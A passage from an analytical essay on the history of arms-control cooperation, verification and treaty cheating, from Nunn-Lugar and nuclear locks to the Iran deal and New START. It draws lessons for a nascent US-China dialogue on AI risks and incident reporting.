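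Russia ended the arrangement when it no longer needed the money. In October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the agreement on existing terms. A narrower agreement replaced it in June 2013, ending the Pentagon's work on Russian missiles and chemical weapons but letting some nuclear security projects continue. In December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, Russian officials told the Americans that most of the remaining work would stop too. Negotiators could not count on the same incentive in an AI agreement, because China can pay for its own safety work.

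### Which safety technologies can rivals share?

Knowledge can be useful even to a rich rival. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines four cases in which the United States decided whether to share technology that makes nuclear weapons safer or harder to steal. Much of the study concerns permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code.

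The Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union about these locks between 1961 and 1963. One official described them in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The first locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could design their own once they knew that such a thing worked, so Americans could help by explaining the idea without revealing how their warheads were built.

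By the 1990s the locks were part of a warhead's internal electronics, so explaining how a modern one worked meant explaining much of the weapon around it. Between 1990 and 1999 the United States withheld the technology from China, although its relations with Beijing were far better than its relations with Moscow had been in 1962. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had only recently begun to exchange visits, and the contacts ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

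Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon, so they gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites, but not advanced locks. Pakistani officers also feared that any lock from Washington would contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

Between 1994 and 2007 the United States shared complex technology with Russia. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on systems for protecting and keeping track of nuclear material. Many of them already knew each other from measuring the size of nuclear tests together in 1988. Russian institutes could adapt the designs and make much of the equipment themselves, so they didn't have to trust sealed American devices.

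Ding explains the pattern by the complexity of the technology. Rivals can share a simple technology even when relations are hostile, because they can pass it on as a general idea. Complex technologies depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working side by side and can't easily write down. Sharing that knowledge exposes secrets on both sides, so it requires established ties between the rivals' scientists.

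Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor, relatively friendly and at obvious risk of theft, which alone might explain the cooperation. The comparison between the Soviet Union and China is stronger evidence for Ding's argument, because the United States helped the more hostile rival with the simpler device. Ties between scientists also need political protection. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI (2026), a group that Nunn co-founded, competition between the two countries has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026, though not for negotiations between their governments.

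If the pattern holds for AI, general ideas, such as how to prepare for an emergency shutdown, should be easy to share. Detailed methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon would be harder to share, because they could also reveal how to improve the model.

Making a rival's weapons safer could also increase the danger, because a government that feels protected from accidents may take more risks. To use invented numbers, suppose a lock cuts the yearly chance of an accident with an assembled weapon from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the owner then keeps 300 weapons assembled instead of 100, the yearly chance of at least one accident rises from about 2 percent to about 3 percent. This was a real worry with Pakistan, which was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles. Good locks might have encouraged it to keep them together.

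The American record is consistent with this worry. The United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and later increased the number of weapons there to about 7,000. NATO had other reasons for wanting more weapons, so the locks may have made little difference. A donor can reduce the risk by offering help only with measures that don't make deployment easier, such as better guards at storage sites. With AI, a technique that made models more obedient would also make them more useful to an army, and a laboratory that had it might feel free to train its next model sooner.

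### Preventing accidents without cutting arsenals

Rivals can agree on how to behave around each other's weapons without limiting the weapons. These agreements, called confidence-building measures, are easier to sustain than arms cuts when neither side wants an accident. If two captains on a collision course each expect the other to turn right, neither gains by turning left. The rule breaks down when one side wants to frighten the other, because it may then gain by steering toward the other's ship.

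In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and the two sides' aircraft flew low over each other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks on each other and use agreed signals. They reported violations through naval attachés and met every year, away from the press, to review them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail.

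The evidence that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked is good but indirect. In 1985 John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Sean Lynn-Jones reached a similar conclusion that year in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. Better relations could explain the first few years of the decline, but not why it lasted into the early 1980s, when relations were terrible. Both navies also had professional reasons to keep the rules, since their own crews were at risk. Even so, in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet waters.

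The United States and China have had less success with similar rules. They set up regular maritime safety talks in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters in 2014. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Beijing objects to the American patrols themselves, so it has a reason to make them uncomfortable. The talks continue, and officers from both militaries reviewed the rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

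Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier used the same line to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing.

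Nobody can count the wars that hotlines have prevented, so the evidence consists of episodes like this one. A hotline also helps only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Each side also had to announce certain missile launches in advance.

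The Vienna Document, which European and North American states adopted in 1990 and later updated, is meant to prevent surprise attacks on land. Its members exchange data on their forces every year and accept a few inspections. They must announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead and invite observers to those of at least 13,000. For a 2017 exercise, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, while Western governments suspected that far more were taking part. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure to give Russia 48 hours to explain its build-up near the border. Russia did not reply, and invaded that month.

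The inspections probably made ordinary exercises less alarming, particularly in the 1990s, but this can't be tested because there is no count of incidents comparable to the navies'. The document could not stop a government that had decided to attack. It was most useful in 2022 because Russia's silence served as a warning.

### The American-Chinese AI dialogue

The AI arrangements that the United States and China have begun to build most resemble the hotline. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their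 militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The American and Chinese announcements differed slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called it AI.

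Neither statement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. An escaped model, a cyberattack by AI agents and a theft of model weights would all be serious, but a government might want to hide any of them. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the unsettled questions: which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Someone involved on the Chinese side said that negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics for November.

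Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparations, set out a more ambitious agenda on 10 November. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

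Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Bessent gave the most specific account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation, and that competition between their countries would not affect this.

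The pledge extends a narrower one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge is much harder to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds, and Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It may survive anyway, because each country has its own reasons not to let software start a war.

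It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and incident communication, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The governments may therefore count the summit itself as that exchange. But five days after the summit, a caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Bessent's account of Shenzhen mentions the military pledge but no separate session on incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

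## What happened when parties to arms agreements cheated?

A country can gain from cheating on arms limits, unlike hotlines or rules for safe navigation, and several countries have cheated. The important facts in each case below are what the breach was, how long the others took to detect it, how they responded, whether the agreement survived and whether the danger grew. These cases are famous, so they can't show how common cheating is. Most parties to most of these treaties seem to have kept them, but nobody can count the breaches that went unnoticed.

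### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it at once. Before ratifying it in 1975, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company but worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox for the military. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, but Moscow could not send inspectors to check.

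In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the story plausible. Strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

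The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme, partly because they did not want to damage other negotiations. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The State Department has since concluded that Russia still has an offensive programme.

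No country left the Biological Weapons Convention over the Soviet breach, and more than 180 now belong to it. Staying was easy for the other parties because they did not want biological weapons back. But the treaty's survival did not protect them from the Soviet programme, which grew for years while the treaty was in force.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles. Large radars are the slowest part of such a defence to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors. Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, that faced across its own territory.

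In 1983, American satellites spotted a building that Soviet officials said was for tracking spacecraft. It was actually an early-warning radar, in a location that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. The planners had apparently chosen the site to save money, since a legal one would have meant building on permafrost in the far north. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of a violation but stayed in the treaty. It could wait because one unfinished radar could not protect a country without a network of interceptors.

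In 1987 Moscow let members of Congress visit the radar site. Washington later said it would not sign START while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it and admitted the violation. The United States had succeeded by withholding a new agreement that Moscow wanted while keeping the old one. Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered as much, since his predecessors had made no such concession.

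The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 so that it could build more missile defences. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, notes that Russia was complying at the time. In his view, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He also suggests that cheating is less risky for a government with no opposition parties or free press to expose it.

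### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled, and each side then relied on satellites and spies. Around 2008 Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test missiles for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test could appear legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

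By 2011, American officials suspected that a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and announced the violation in 2014. Russia denied it, and eventually said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of cheating, saying that American launchers for missile interceptors in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The two sides met in the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. Washington imposed sanctions on companies involved in making the missile, which Russia had already begun deploying. The United States gave Russia a 60-day ultimatum in December 2018 and left the treaty in August 2019.

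Sixteen days after withdrawing from the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in 2025 it dropped the promise.

The breach was only one reason the treaty ended. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in this range, which some American officials wanted to match. Perkovich suggests that Russia, too, may have thought the balance of forces had turned against it since 1987. If so, the American withdrawal freed the United States to respond but deprived Russia of little it still wanted.

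### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in a tiny amount. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over about three years. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice ran out.

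In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Instead it negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The freeze lasted eight years. Two larger reactors that North Korea had been building decayed beyond repair, which deprived it of most of the plutonium it might have made. But the oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour concrete for the first power reactor until August 2002, the year before it was supposed to be ready.

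North Korea had meanwhile been secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, which offers another route to a bomb. The United States confronted it in October 2002 and, with its partners, stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and outside researchers now estimate that it has around 50.

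Critics of the framework say that it rewarded cheating. Its defenders reply that the uranium programme was years from producing a bomb, whereas the frozen fuel at Yongbyon already held enough plutonium for about half a dozen. North Korea began extracting that plutonium within months of the framework's collapse, which supports the defenders' view that it was the more immediate threat, but does not prove that more oil would have persuaded North Korea to give up uranium enrichment.

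### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its army fired sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400, though other estimates are lower. President Obama threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia then negotiated a plan under which Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. The threat was coercion, and it is hard to believe Syria would have joined without it.

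Syria hid part of its chemical weapons programme. In April 2014 its helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine, which has many legal uses but is banned as a weapon. Inspectors confirmed within months that someone was using chlorine, but they had no authority to name the attacker. A joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, blamed the Syrian government in 2016. It blamed the government again after a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the team's renewal.

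The Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war up to early 2019, about 90% of them after August 2013. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017, and in 2018 it joined Britain and France in striking three more sites. Reported attacks then became rare, but by that time the government had retaken most of the rebel areas near Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, with no visible effect. Syria cooperated broadly with inspectors only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024.

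The convention still limited the harm in Syria. Most of the new attacks used chlorine, which usually kills far fewer people than sarin, and a government with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals could have killed many more.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Inspectors could monitor its plants continuously. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, a procedure was supposed to settle the dispute within 24 days.

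The UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. This gave the other parties more time to respond if Iran cheated, so they did not have to rely on its good faith.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016 it twice found slightly more heavy water, a material used in some reactors, than the deal allowed, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. Iran was less forthcoming about its past nuclear work. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Western officials think the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran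 to the UN Security Council*).

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year. European governments tried to preserve trade with Iran, but most large companies would not risk losing the American market. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one step at a time, usually announcing each step in advance and offering to reverse it if sanctions relief returned. It began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, after an explosion at its main enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. It also restricted inspections and, in 2022, removed monitoring cameras.

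| | 2013, before any limits | 2016 to mid-2019 | Early June 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Enriched uranium | Several tonnes | At most 300 kg | About 9 tonnes, including some 440 kg at 60% | Unknown |
| Time to make material for one bomb | 2–3 months | About a year | About a week | Unknown |
| Inspectors' access | Regular visits to declared sites | Continuous monitoring | Regular visits, but fewer powers and cameras | None to the bombed sites |

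Iran reached 60 percent enrichment a decade before the deal's cap on enrichment was due to end in 2031, after the American withdrawal had removed its main reason to wait. Defenders of the withdrawal point out that Iran could have expanded its programme legally once the limits expired, and that some limits on centrifuges would have ended in 2026.

### Strikes, snapback and war

On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). But inspectors had been due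 to visit another plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany responded at the end of August by starting the deal's snapback procedure. The old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only block the relief. No resolution passed, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid.

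Snapback gave the other parties a strong remedy against Iran, but when the United States left the deal, Iran could only stop keeping its own promises. Snapback also came too late to have much effect, because the most damaging sanctions, the American ones, had been back since 2018. In September 2025 Iran reached an understanding with the International Atomic Energy Agency on resuming inspections, but abandoned it after the UN sanctions returned.

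Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that offered much the same exchange as the 2015 deal. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed that its enriched stock would at least be diluted under the agency's supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the details. The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the memorandum was announced, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

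The governments also disagreed about who should act first. Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the agency's head expected inspectors to return during the negotiations, but Iran would admit them only after a final deal. The 60 days ran out in August without a deal. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new penalty, which makes action by the Council unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That same week, Liechtenstein writes, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

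By December 2026 the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was dead and nothing had replaced it. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's atomic agency said early that month that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks. He had earlier ruled out inspections of the damaged sites as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks on them, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. In September, however, Iran's president had said that the country would accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

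The strikes left Iran with no enrichment plant that outsiders know to be working, which sanctions had not done. They also caused inspectors to lose track of Iran's 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency now says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran is probably less able to build a bomb than it was in early June 2025, but a secret attempt would be harder to notice.

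### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped supplying data, but promised to keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia breached the treaty openly, so the United States knew about it immediately.

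The United States closely matched Russia's breach by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. But it kept to the treaty's limits and offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again. Axelrod recommended this kind of limited retaliation. It kept the dispute from becoming an arms build-up, but it did not bring the inspectors back.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep observing its limits, but Washington rejected the offer. The offer would have constrained the two sides less than it seemed to because, as Lewis and Stein point out, each side can decide for itself which weapons count once the treaty's definitions are gone. The US Navy could also load more warheads onto its submarines and reopen launch tubes it had closed to comply with the treaty, and Russia would be unable to confirm either change.

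*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported no sign by late September that the United States or Russia had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is weak reassurance, because satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile and inspectors had not done so since 2020. American officials denied reports of an informal deal to respect the old limits. The Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun. The United States wants China to take part, China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

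### Responding without ending the agreement

For most of the history of arms control, a party that discovered a breach could do little except complain, cheat in return or leave. Egel and Vaynman argue that leaving destroys the whole agreement and that the parties may never negotiate and ratify another. Later agreements have provided three ways to respond without leaving.

A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties discuss suspicious activity in private. The first, under the ABM Treaty, began meeting in Geneva in the early 1970s. The Soviets complained there that shelters over American missile silos hid them from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The Americans complained that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against long-range missiles, and the tests stopped. Such a commission can prevent false alarms that would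 set off a feud under tit for tat, but it can't make a government admit a deliberate breach. Moscow gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar only after six years of discussion and public pressure, and the INF commission never resolved the dispute over the 9M729.

Suspension stops part of an agreement while leaving the rest in force. One party can stop meeting the obligation the other has broken, as the United States did when it withheld its New START data, or all the members can take away a cheater's privileges, as the OPCW did with Syria's vote. The penalty can be small enough that members are willing to impose it, and easy to reverse. It works only if the cheater values what it loses, and Assad evidently did not value Syria's vote enough to comply.

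Snapback makes a larger penalty automatic, so that the cheater's friends can't block it. It should deter cheating best when the potential cheater is still receiving the deal's benefits and the party that triggers snapback is keeping the deal. Neither condition held when snapback was used against Iran in 2025, so that case is a poor test of snapback in an agreement that both sides are still honouring. It does show that one powerful party can make the threat empty by withdrawing its benefits too early.

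### Does cheating end cooperation?

Egel and Vaynman argued in 2021 that cheating often does not cause arms agreements to collapse. The Soviet Union violated SALT II, an agreement limiting long-range weapons, by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and it violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. They write that neither agreement collapsed as a result, and that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the violations were still unresolved. Few countries started using chemical weapons after Syria did, or sought nuclear weapons after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

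A breach need not prevent the next agreement. The United States extended New START in 2021, less than two years after it left the INF Treaty over Russia's 9M729 missile. SALT II is a weaker example because cheating helped end it, even though cooperation on other weapons continued. The Senate never ratified the treaty, and in 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer observe its limits. American forces exceeded those limits that November.

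The global treaties lasted partly because, even after one member cheated, the others still benefited from each other's restraint. Japan would gain little by building a bomb to punish North Korea if South Korea and Taiwan then built bombs too. When one side of a two-country treaty cheats, the other has no such benefit to preserve. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably fare more like the INF Treaty than the Biological Weapons Convention.

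An agreement's survival can also be a misleading measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention outlasted its worst breach because the other parties did not know how bad the breach was and did not want biological weapons of their own. The Iran deal failed even though Iran was keeping to its limits. Some rules have also weakened more gradually than Egel and Vaynman suggest. Perkovich notes that Russia has used chemical weapons to assassinate people, and in 2024 the United States accused it of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops.

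Egel and Vaynman also argue that an agreement can be worth keeping after a breach because of the information it provides. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. Russia restricted flights near its border with Georgia and over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic. The United States responded by limiting some Russian flights, then left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left a year later. Egel and Vaynman call the information from these flights critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Washington could also show the photographs to allies and opponents without revealing what its spy satellites could do.

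Critics of the treaty replied that American satellites already took better pictures and that Russia used its own flights to study American infrastructure. Because of those satellites, the United States lost less than its allies, many of which have few or none. Even so, Russia had restricted flights over only a small part of its territory, and by leaving, the United States lost the right to fly over all of it. Similarly, American officials knew less about Russian forces after New START inspections stopped, although both sides said they were keeping to the limits.

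The other parties usually had years to find a breach and decide what to do. A radar like the one at Krasnoyarsk takes most of a decade to build, and North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after expelling the inspectors. The parties to an AI agreement may have only months before a breakout succeeds, which is too little time for the patient diplomacy that worked at Krasnoyarsk.

| Case | Breach | Time to detect | Response | Did the agreement survive? | Did the danger grow? |
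|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Secret programme | Suspicion after 4 years, strong evidence after 14 | Private pressure, then visits | Yes | Yes, until at least the early 1990s |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Radar in a forbidden place | About 3 years | Protests; refusal to sign START | Yes, until the US left in 2002 | Little |
| 9M729 missile | Secret tests, then deployment | About 3 years to suspect it | Talks, sanctions, withdrawal | No | Yes |
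| North Korea | Hidden plutonium, then uranium enrichment; exit | Up to 3 years for plutonium, longer for uranium | Aid for a freeze, then its withdrawal; UN sanctions | The treaty did; the Agreed Framework did not | Yes, after an eight-year freeze |
| Syria | Hidden stocks and chemical attacks | Months to confirm chlorine use, 2 years to assign blame | Air strikes; loss of voting rights | Yes | Attacks continued, but with a much smaller stockpile |
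| Iran deal | Open breaches after the US left | Almost none | Sanctions, sabotage, snapback, war | No | Yes until June 2025; unclear since |
| Open Skies | Restrictions on flights | Almost none | Matching restrictions, then US withdrawal | Yes, but without the US and Russia | Slightly, through lost information |
| New START | Refusal of inspections and data | None | Matching suspension | Until it expired in 2026 | No visible build-up, but much less information |

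## Did these agreements reduce the danger on balance?

Most arms agreements have a good compliance record, but governments usually sign agreements they already expect to keep. Because of this selection effect, an agreement can have an excellent record without changing anyone's behaviour.

Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no real interest in nuclear weapons, and that 1 percent of them try to build one anyway in an average year. The other 20 are tempted, and 20 percent of them try. All 80 uninterested countries and 5 of the tempted ones then join a treaty that has no influence on anyone. About 2 percent of members will try to build a bomb in a given year, compared with 20 percent of outsiders. The treaty will appear to prevent nine in ten attempts, although the difference comes entirely from which countries joined.

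Selection can also make a useful agreement look useless. The United States negotiates arms limits with its rivals, and today has no need to negotiate them with Britain or France. Pairs of countries with arms treaties may therefore have more crises than pairs without them, even if the treaties reduce the danger.

Secret breaches distort the record further. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s. Its weapons programme came to light only after its defeat in 1991, when the country may have been less than a year from a first nuclear test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, researchers might still count it as having complied in those years.

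### Comparing like with like

The ideal test would be to rerun history without the treaty. Since that is impossible, researchers compare members with outsiders that were otherwise alike, a method called matching. In the invented example, they would compare tempted members with tempted outsiders, find that 20 percent of each group try to build a bomb, and correctly conclude that the treaty does nothing.

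Matching members with similarly tempted outsiders works only if researchers can tell which countries are tempted. They can measure a country's wealth, alliances and disputes with its neighbours, but a government that wants a bomb has reason to hide it. Matching also can't correct for attempts that go undetected. Suppose a treaty has no effect, and 20 percent of tempted countries try to build a bomb whether or not they are members. If researchers learn of every attempt by outsiders but only half of those by members, they will record rates of 20 percent and 10 percent, and the treaty will seem to halve the danger. Researchers could instead miss more attempts by outsiders, since inspectors search members more thoroughly.

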